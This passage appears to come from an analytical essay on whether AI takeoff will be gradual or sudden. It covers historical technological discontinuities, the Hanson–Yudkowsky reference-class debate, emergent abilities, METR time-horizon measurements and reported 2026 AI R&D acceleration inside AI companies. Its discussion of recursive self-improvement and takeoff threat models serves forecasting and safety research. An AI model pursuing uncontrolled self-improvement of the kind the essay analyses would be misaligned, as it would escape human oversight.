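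Dividing the ten events by the 38 trends would be worse, since one event can break many trends. The 1919 flight set records for carrying both passengers and weapons. If the researchers had also tracked parcel speed, the same flight would presumably have added a third jump.

On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, but those jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress made. So a forecaster might give a 0.1% chance that a trend will jump next year and a 14% chance that a particular milestone will be reached by a jump. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary technologies, given how AI Impacts chose its cases.

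Nuño Sempere, a researcher, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the technologies. He guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four, or 8%. He rounded this up to 10%.

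Among technologies with big jumps, excluding printing, the jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1% chance per year. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology jumps at all gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The match is less impressive than it looks because Sempere counts no years before 1750, whereas some of AI Impacts' trends cover thousands of years.

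Sempere warned that his interest in discontinuities might have led him to see too many of them, and that Wikipedia's editors might have favoured certain technologies. There is a little support for his guess that closer study would confirm a third of the jumps. AI Impacts had also studied eight of his technologies. He had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. An AI Impacts researcher added that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, were very broad. A broad field contains so many technologies that at least one will probably have a jump, even if jumps are rare.

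Sempere adjusted the survey's result upward to reach his own estimate of about 30% for AI, but admitted that he had no principled method for doing so. Rohin Shah adjusted it downward, and thought the starting estimate for AI should perhaps be as low as 5%. AI was already a sixty-year-old field, so researchers might have made the easiest discoveries. A jump around human-level AI is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

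### Grace's earlier case against a jump in AI

In 2018, Grace of AI Impacts concluded that jumps of more than ten years' progress were rare. The group had verified only about five at the time. She also considered eleven arguments that AI would be an exception, including those from human evolution and self-improvement, and found none compelling.

In many of her replies, Grace argues that if a proposed cause produced large jumps, we should already have seen it do so in other technologies. For example, one argument is that developers could suddenly fill the world with copies of the first human-level AI. Grace answers that any software can be copied. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it doesn't cause a jump because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. She doubts that copying could create a jump, though it could make an existing one more important.

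Another argument is that steady technical progress might bring a sudden gain in value once it passes some threshold. Grace imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful when their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullets might suddenly become much faster, but buyers would gain little because the new guns would also cost far more. Nuclear weapons fit this reasoning fairly well, since their great power did not clearly make destruction cheaper.

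The later survey weakens Grace's reply to a third argument, that uneven skills could cause a sudden jump. A machine can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than the person at some parts. Grace answered that one kind of system often replaces another, yet large jumps are rare, so uneven skills must seldom cause them. But this is roughly how aircraft and missiles broke the Atlantic records. They were already much faster than the competition before they had the range to cross. Thresholds and uneven abilities have caused large jumps, at least on narrow measures. By 2020 Grace thought that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

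*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* gives a different objection, from Nate Soares and Yudkowsky. They think the main question is whether early human-level AI will come from existing systems that keep improving at their usual pace or from new systems that improve much faster. Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually meant a new system doing much better than the one before it, and that a jump during the training of a single system mattered only if it had that result. The superconductors of 1986 and 1987 show that Soares and Yudkowsky's concern is reasonable, because the first of the new materials was only modestly ahead of the trend but led to much faster progress.

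### Crowded industries and unexpected prototypes

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over what such cases implied for AI. Christiano argued that an innovation can improve quickly while few people are working on it, but that it usually has little effect at that stage. By the time it has become an industry that matters to the economy, many companies have invested in it and have already made the easy improvements. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, needed much more work before it was useful, which partly explains why so few people had been trying to build one.

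Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as close to the most extreme plausible case. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's munitions spending, but it still needed years and tens of billions of dollars to build the bomb. He thought that a few more years and a similar sum would have made nuclear weapons a significantly cheaper means of destruction, but not absurdly so. He asked Yudkowsky for other technologies whose effects had been as sudden as those Yudkowsky expected from AI.

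Yudkowsky thought that Christiano was looking at investment too broadly. Plenty of people had been investing in ways to travel and fight, but few were working on the particular designs that became the first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb. He argued that important advances often happen where there is too little investment to guarantee that a competitor has already built something similar. He gave Bitcoin as a more recent example, since nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

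He also suspected that people could make almost any history look smooth by choosing the measure afterwards. Even nuclear weapons might seem unremarkable on a graph of destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry. A reader of Sempere's survey similarly complained that ships may have grown steadily for centuries, but that this would not have helped the Aztecs when large European ships arrived.

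The survey offers Christiano some support, because the measures closest to a product's purpose or value had the fewest jumps. But there were only nine such measures, and Grace left open whether jumps are rarer when more people are trying to improve the measure. The superconductor record is a partial counterexample. Physicists had pursued higher temperatures for 75 years, and the breakthrough came when two of them looked beyond alloys, which many others were studying. Christiano could fairly reply that the breakthrough did not transform the economy.

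His rule also needs a way to decide in advance how crowded a field is. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many had worked on flight, counting balloons and airships. AI could attract enormous investment while only one small group pursues the design that turns out to matter. Someone could then defend the rule by calling the result an innovation in an uncrowded field. Yudkowsky can point to real thresholds in physics and engineering, but he gives no way to tell beforehand which neglected prototype is about to cross one.

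### No jumps in intelligence itself

The ten events made something taller, larger, faster or more powerful, or allowed a material to work at a higher temperature. None was an advance in intelligence. Of the other trends, only those in chess and image recognition concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

The printing press is probably the closest technology has come to a jump in intelligence, because it changed how people preserved and shared knowledge. Western Europe's output of books had been doubling every 104 years, and it began doubling every 43 years soon after the press arrived. AI Impacts measured a jump in output at that point, but the earlier record was so uneven that other centuries had jumps nearly as large.

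## Which past events belong in the same class as advanced AI?

The histories of life, hominins, growth modes and inventions each suggest a different course for AI, so a forecaster has to decide which of them AI most resembles. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and an outcome that is common in one may be rare in another.

The 19th-century logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, and Smith belongs to both groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here would be English people with tuberculosis. But narrower classes have fewer members. For self-improving AI,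 the narrowest class has no past members, and every broader class includes events that differ from such AI in important ways.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every main interpretation of probability, including those that don't define probabilities as frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts should shape that belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem when many predictions are made at once, but they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can use data from thousands of customers to check which groupings predict claims, but no comparable data exist for AI takeoffs.

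| Class | Past cases | Feature shared with AI | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ways of searching for designs | 2: natural selection and human thought | A new process starts producing designs | A sharp break with everything before |
| Hominin evolution | 1 lineage | A mind becomes able to do many unrelated things | Fairly smooth growth in the mind, then abrupt effects on the world |
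| Growth modes | 3 speed-ups | A new source of growth spreads through the economy | A transition of a few years at most, then output doubling in weeks or months |
| Technologies | 38 trends in AI Impacts' survey | People invest in it and improve it for use | Mostly gradual progress, with occasional large jumps |
| Earlier AI systems | 2 trends in the same survey, for chess and image recognition | Developers build it from software and chips | No jump of ten years or more |

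Human origins appear in three of the five rows and suggest something different in each. A row with more cases isn't necessarily the better one to use, since we may learn less about AI from 38 trends in bridges, ships and explosives than from one closely related event.

Even people who agree on a class can disagree about what it predicts. In a discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Hanson said that the obvious guide to meeting aliens was earlier cases of contact. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead extrapolate a trend in those cases towards more peaceful contact as technology advanced. He thought Hanson used that sort of trend when predicting that AIs would trade with people.

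### What counts as similar

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson argues that whether two things are similar depends on what we want to know. We need a hammer's length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil to work out how hard it hits, but we need its length and conductivity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Someone decorating a wall could treat a mask of the same colour and texture as similar to the hammer, but someone packing a tool kit could not.

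Hanson analyzed the creation of machine minds using concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth. He thought these concepts showed that humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to AI. As he understood Yudkowsky's scenario, stronger feedback would suddenly speed up growth in a largely self-contained system whose ability depended mainly on its knowledge. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing ideas about growth on systems of that general kind. In a later post, which Yudkowsky quotes in his 2013 paper, Hanson warned that new concepts are easy to invent and that people should show they are useful on familiar subjects before applying them to distant ones.

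Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that to call human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI each a "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He wanted to know what justified the grouping. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A chemist could predict the same thing even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, by knowing that it contains a poison that stops nerves from controlling muscles.

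Yudkowsky also found unstated causal reasoning in Hanson's own example. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its mass and volume. But shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume and would be very awkward to carry. We notice this when we imagine packing the kit. Yudkowsky concluded that people need some idea of the causes before they can choose which features to compare.

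Hanson's position survives this point in a weaker form. He later wrote that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well their concepts have been tested. If so, his advantage over Yudkowsky is that economists had used his concepts successfully on other subjects, though not to predict what happens when machines replace most human thinking.

Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson's class was simply "things that do sudden growth speedups". If events qualify only because growth sped up, the class excludes new technologies that didn't speed up growth, so it can't show how likely AI is to do so. It might still indicate how large the next speed-up would be.

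A base rate would require a larger class, such as all bursts in which tools helped improve one another. Hanson wrote that no more than three of these bursts in human history had substantially changed world growth, but he did not count how many ended without doing so.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked well, but only for certain problems. In *The Weak Inside View* he divided forecasting problems into three kinds and recommended a different method for each:

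- If every part of a problem is precisely predictable, a detailed model can give an exact answer to a question nobody has faced before. Engineers could plot the first moon rocket's path before its launch.
- If a problem closely resembles many earlier ones, and people tend to be too optimistic about it, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan.
- If a problem is new and its underlying causes have changed, the best available method is to reason about those causes. The forecaster should draw only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments are lopsided. Yudkowsky called this the weak inside view.

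The best evidence for the outside view comes from problems of the second kind. In experiments that Yudkowsky describes in the 2010 essay, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished an average of three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to complete an essay ten days before its deadline but finished one day before. *The Outside View isn’t magic* points out that errors like these are consistently in the same direction, so people can use past results to correct them. Forecasters of AI takeoff can't make this correction because they have no record of past errors.

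Yudkowsky compares past cases to balls drawn from a barrel. If a student has handed in dozens of essays at the last minute, the next essay is another draw from the same barrel, because it resembles the earlier essays about as much as they resemble one another, and much the same forces affect them all. AI differs from the origin of life, the spread of farming and the invention of the steam engine in more ways than one essay differs from another.

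### When the causes of a trend change

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky connected this argument to the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. While the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a pattern called the Phillips curve. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s the US had both high inflation and high unemployment.

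Lucas drew the general lesson that a pattern may fail when someone changes the conditions behind it. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what does not depend on policy, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The same reasoning lies behind Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil's forecast for Moore's Law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double every 18 months or so. If the engineers who design chips were themselves programs running on them, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5 and so on:

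18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

This crude calculation fits infinitely many doublings into three years. Yudkowsky did not believe the figure, but he thought it gave the right direction. In 2008 he did not object to extending Moore's Law to 2015, because people would still be designing the chips.

Hanson has a better defence against the Lucas critique than his exchange with Yudkowsky brought out. His growth modes had different causes, yet each sped up growth by a broadly similar factor, so the pattern might hold through another change of cause. But AI would differ from all three human modes, in which people did the thinking.

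The critique also limits what Yudkowsky can infer from hominins. Natural selection made hominin brains more capable, but AI developers use a different method on a different material. He therefore has to assume that improving minds is roughly as hard when both the method and the material change. He expects engineers to do better than natural selection because of his theory of how they search for designs, which fossils can't confirm.

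### How much the weak inside view can show

Yudkowsky didn't claim that his method was very precise. He might say that progress would speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time would halve. He complained in 2013 that anyone who predicted a doubling time between a month and a year was claiming to know too much. But he admitted that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

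The method also lacks a track record. In 2008 Yudkowsky tried to think of a historical case in which a trend had conflicted with a lopsided argument about its causes. He couldn't find one, though he said he might not know enough history.

Examples chosen after the outcome is known can support either method. People have repeatedly feared that shortages of coal, food or oil would stop economic growth. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2 to 3% a year. But anyone who dismissed whatever had never happened before would have been wrong about powered flight and nuclear weapons. A fair comparison would need forecasts made in advance, using both methods on the same questions.

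### If nothing resembles self-improving AI

The argument from past jumps is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is unprecedented. If AI is too different from farming for Hanson's comparison to work, it may also be too different from the first replicator. Someone who rejects all precedents can still expect a sudden takeoff, but can't cite the suddenness of earlier events as evidence for it.

Yudkowsky mostly accepts this consequence. In 2008 he said he would compare the arrival of self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, and only in size. He denied that anyone could extrapolate from one to the other. In the 2010 essay he said that if he had to choose a class, it would contain the origin of life and the arrival of human design, but he declined to argue from it because he thought AI differed too much from both.

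Yudkowsky did not always keep strictly to this position. When Hanson asked what would justify expecting enormous gains from a set of self-improving tools, Yudkowsky suggested that an innovation clearly much larger than farming should have at least as large an impact. This argument treats farming's impact as a minimum, and it works only if we can rank AI and farming on a common scale. People who disagree about which class AI belongs in will probably disagree about the scale too.

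Past events can still provide evidence about the parts of a new process. Yudkowsky argued that a causal model can cover something unprecedented if it consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement. For example, the first replicator resembled nothing before it, but its atoms behaved like all other atoms. Human evolution may show that some small changes to a brain bring large gains, even if it isn't a precedent for AI takeoff as a whole. The argument then depends on how accurately the model describes AI, and adding the Cambrian radiation or the steam engine to a list of jumps doesn't make the model more accurate.

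### Choosing a class to suit the conclusion

Yudkowsky's 2010 essay gives several examples of "reference class tennis". He cited his own two breaks, Hanson's growth modes, and a reader who had put forecasts of a singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class the reader gave a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky pointed out that whatever happened, somebody could claim that one of these classes had been the right one. After a sudden takeoff, people would say that AI had resembled the origin of life. After a general economic acceleration, they would compare it to farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare it to failed prophecies.

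He thought that when everyone finds a different class obvious, this is a warning that the new case is probably too different from all of them. People also disagree about causal models, but he thought they could at least examine the proposed causes and look for evidence. He did not know what two people could do next once they had chosen different classes.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the debate with a single projection and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to end the debate that way, but objected to a post in which Hanson had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception. Yudkowsky thought this made any discussion of how AI differed look like a failing.

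Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, later argued for abandoning the term altogether. He listed the things people had come to call an outside view, including trend extrapolation, trust in expert surveys, and a feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments on shopping and essays had given the term a good reputation, and people were using that reputation to justify methods the experiments had not tested.

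Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, two changes in how designs arise, or three speed-ups in growth, are closer to analogies. He thought the outside view would work far better if there had already been many AI takeoffs. He had heard someone argue that forecasters must use it because nobody has ever seen one, which he considered backwards.

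One reviewer of the essay thought a permanent ban on the term "outside view" went too far, because it still marks a useful distinction even if people misuse it. Another agreed that applying the term to Hanson's growth modes overstated the strength of the reasoning, but kept using it to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his stronger recommendation.

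Analogies meant only to illustrate AI can mislead in the same way. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee, charming now but dangerous when it grows up, could instead have chosen a golden retriever puppy. People raise both animals, and the choice between them depends entirely on what the speaker already believes about AI.

### Engelbart's team and the missing failures

Hanson presented Engelbart's laboratory as a case that a fair class must include. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve one another and keep the results secret until it could dominate most industries. He asked what odds an observer in the 1960s should have given Engelbart's team of doing something similar. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world, and the tools they built did not even make them radically more productive at improving those tools.

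Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's project and self-improving AI astonishing. He thought the project lacked a kind of feedback he called "recursivity". Its computers helped people design better computers, but the people kept the same brains. This distinction is reasonable and could exclude Engelbart from the class. But Yudkowsky drew it after everyone knew the project had failed, and he gave no way to measure recursivity. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the term.

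Some failures are harder to exclude from this class because they involved software working on software. EURISKO was an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky himself asked why it had stopped making progress. He also asked why an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can't keep speeding itself up by working on its own code. His idea of a threshold for self-improvement may explain these failures, but it would fit successes equally well unless someone can estimate in advance where the threshold lies.

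Leaving out such cases can greatly change a forecast. If the class contains only natural selection and human thought, both members transformed the world. Adding Engelbart's team, EURISKO and the self-applied compiler lowers the share to two out of five. Neither fraction is a usable probability, because nobody has a full list of attempts. Some failures may also have left no trace, such as early molecules that copied themselves for a while and then disappeared.

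An example in McKinsey Quarterly shows how counting failures helps a forecaster. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum, and he asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague estimated that 40% had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Someone who asked only the successful teams would have learned how long the work takes, but not how often teams fail to finish it.

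### Tests of membership

These disputes suggest how to choose a reference class. A forecaster should state the rule for membership before looking at how each case turned out, and the rule shouldn't mention the outcome. "Processes that use their own products to improve themselves" leaves the outcome out, while "great leaps in intelligence" and "sudden growth speed-ups" include it. The forecaster then has to search for failures as carefully as for successes.

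Events in the class should also share a cause with AI that affects how suddenly things happen. It helps to remove labels like "singularity" and list the bare facts, as Yudkowsky recommended. "Farming was a singularity and AI will be one" sounds stronger than "people began to plant crops, and their numbers then doubled every 900 years, so machines that design machines will speed up growth by a similar factor."

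A proposed cause should also be consistent with cases outside the favoured class. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists many curves with different shapes. Chipmakers spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially faster chips. The number of scientific papers also grew exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. A theory of how research effort turns into progress should explain all of these cases, and picking the curve that looks most like one's own forecast doesn't explain any of them.

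Forecasters can also test a class by using its earlier members to predict a later one. In Hanson's model, growth sped up 152 times with human hunters and 246 times with farming, when output doubled every 909 years. Another speedup of that size would have made output double every four to six years in the next growth mode. Under industry, it actually doubled about every 15 years. The forecast would have been too fast by a factor of roughly two and a half to four, but much closer than assuming that growth would stay at the farming rate. This counts in favour of Hanson's class, although he already knew about industry when he chose its members.

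None of the five classes in the table passes every test. New ways of searching for designs share the most interesting cause with self-improving AI, but there are only two examples, and the rule for choosing them leaves out failures. There are many technologies, including many ordinary cases, but few of them do any thinking. Earlier AI systems have the most in common with the next ones, since similar companies build them from similar chips and software. But people did most of the research behind those earlier systems, so by the Lucas critique, their record becomes a weaker guide as AI takes over more of that work.

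## Has AI progress so far been smooth or sudden?

AI's own record is easier to study than the older precedents because researchers can give old and new models the same tests, and new data arrive every few weeks. But whether progress looks smooth or sudden depends on how researchers score those tests.

### Emergent abilities

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. As developers trained larger models on more data, the models' average prediction error fell smoothly, but their scores on particular tasks improved less regularly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until their training used about 2 × 10^22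 calculations. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is n tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If errors are independent:

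chance of a perfect answer = p^n

For an answer of ten tokens, steady gains in p give very uneven gains in the score:

| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden rise became a smooth one. Using larger test sets, they also found that small models that had appeared to score zero were doing slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under one of two strict scoring rules. The researchers could also make image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

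Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement. But a strict score may still be the one that matters, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. In that case the model's usefulness does jump, though anyone who tracked its accuracy per token could have predicted the jump.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the sudden jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their average prediction error instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that error fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. Snell and colleagues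 could use this to predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that is about seven months' notice.

### Time horizons

Most tests of AI stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this for longer by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and the time horizon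 is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

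METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) once it made up a large share of their computing budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

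These figures show the overall pace much better than they show whether a particular model jumped. According to METR (2026), the true horizon could historically be about twice or half the estimate, and the uncertainty grew as models became too capable for the tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a plausible range of 5 to 66. At the current pace, going from 5 hours to 66 takes more than a year, so a model could be several months ahead of or behind the trend without anyone being able to tell.

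The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons changes little under most changes to the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including the people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If every task's time is wrong by the same proportion, all the horizons shift by the same proportion and their growth rate stays the same. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than typical experts, so METR would have recorded times that were too short for those tasks and underestimated how fast horizons were growing.

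A reliable slope still doesn't measure general intelligence. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to use a computer by looking at the screen. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that tests can rank models but can't show whether the underlying ability improved a lot or a little.

### A jump in level or a steeper slope

AI can get ahead of its earlier trend through a single jump or through faster progress. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year. One new series of models starts 5 points above the trend and then improves at the old pace. Another starts on the trend but gains 20 points a year. After six months, both are 5 points above the old trend, or half a year ahead, so nobody could tell them apart by their latest scores alone. After two years, the first is still half a year ahead, while the second is two years ahead.

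The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 seems to have brought both a jump in AI capabilities and faster progress afterwards. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI capabilities. For each measure, it fitted eight possible curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results. On three of the four, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Record temperatures for superconductors followed a similar pattern in the 1980s, when they jumped and then kept rising faster than before.

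Several steadily accelerating curves fit the data almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress sped up once or continuously. The three measures are also weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, an index of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which isn't what developers have been training them for. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a modest change.

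### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

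Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because some results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others came from tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum. Such tests can hide a jump in ability, while all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden.

The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

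*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the model's skill at cyberattacks as a step up over earlier models, at a time when AI cyber skills were already improving rapidly.

### Acceleration inside AI companies

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Mythos Preview was part of a faster trend at Anthropic rather than an isolated leap. He accepts that the company's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks its unreleased models rule that out because they continue along a steeper line. Including the latest of them raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

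In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The estimate came from an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

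METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess as about 80%. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted any of them could have sustained it. Staff said AI helped mainly by assisting people and had made few fully independent contributions so far. The attribution is harder to check than the slope because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

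In October, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in AI research in its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than three-quarters of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. Argon was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

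The next month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, did attribute the faster pace of releases and improvements to AI's help in developing new models, as Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports. The interview included no figure for the effect, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026). Only the October report included measurements, but the two accounts could both be right, because Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models than the report covered.

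OpenAI's figures also suggest a modest change. A second iXBT article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compares the slope of the company's internal index with Epoch AI's public estimate.

| Company | Recent slope | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October 2025 | Its own earlier models | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Since April 2026 | Its own earlier models | 1.3, not statistically significant |
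| OpenAI | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024 | 1.2 |

The ratios come from different tests and periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Only about half a year of DeepMind's data could show a change in slope, and a 30% speed-up is within the range METR considered possible at Anthropic. Still, if AI were already causing a sudden takeoff at all three companies, the numbers in this table should be much larger.

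Progress on the companies' everyday work also lags behind the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is rapid, but they still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which is far from the 27-hour horizon in METR's tests. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as their agents improve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, and that extrapolating from METR's chart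 greatly exaggerates what AI will soon do.

METR's tests of judgement show how a strict measure can miss gradual progress. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet within a year the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". A count of useful evaluations would have stayed at zero throughout, so a later rise might seem sudden.

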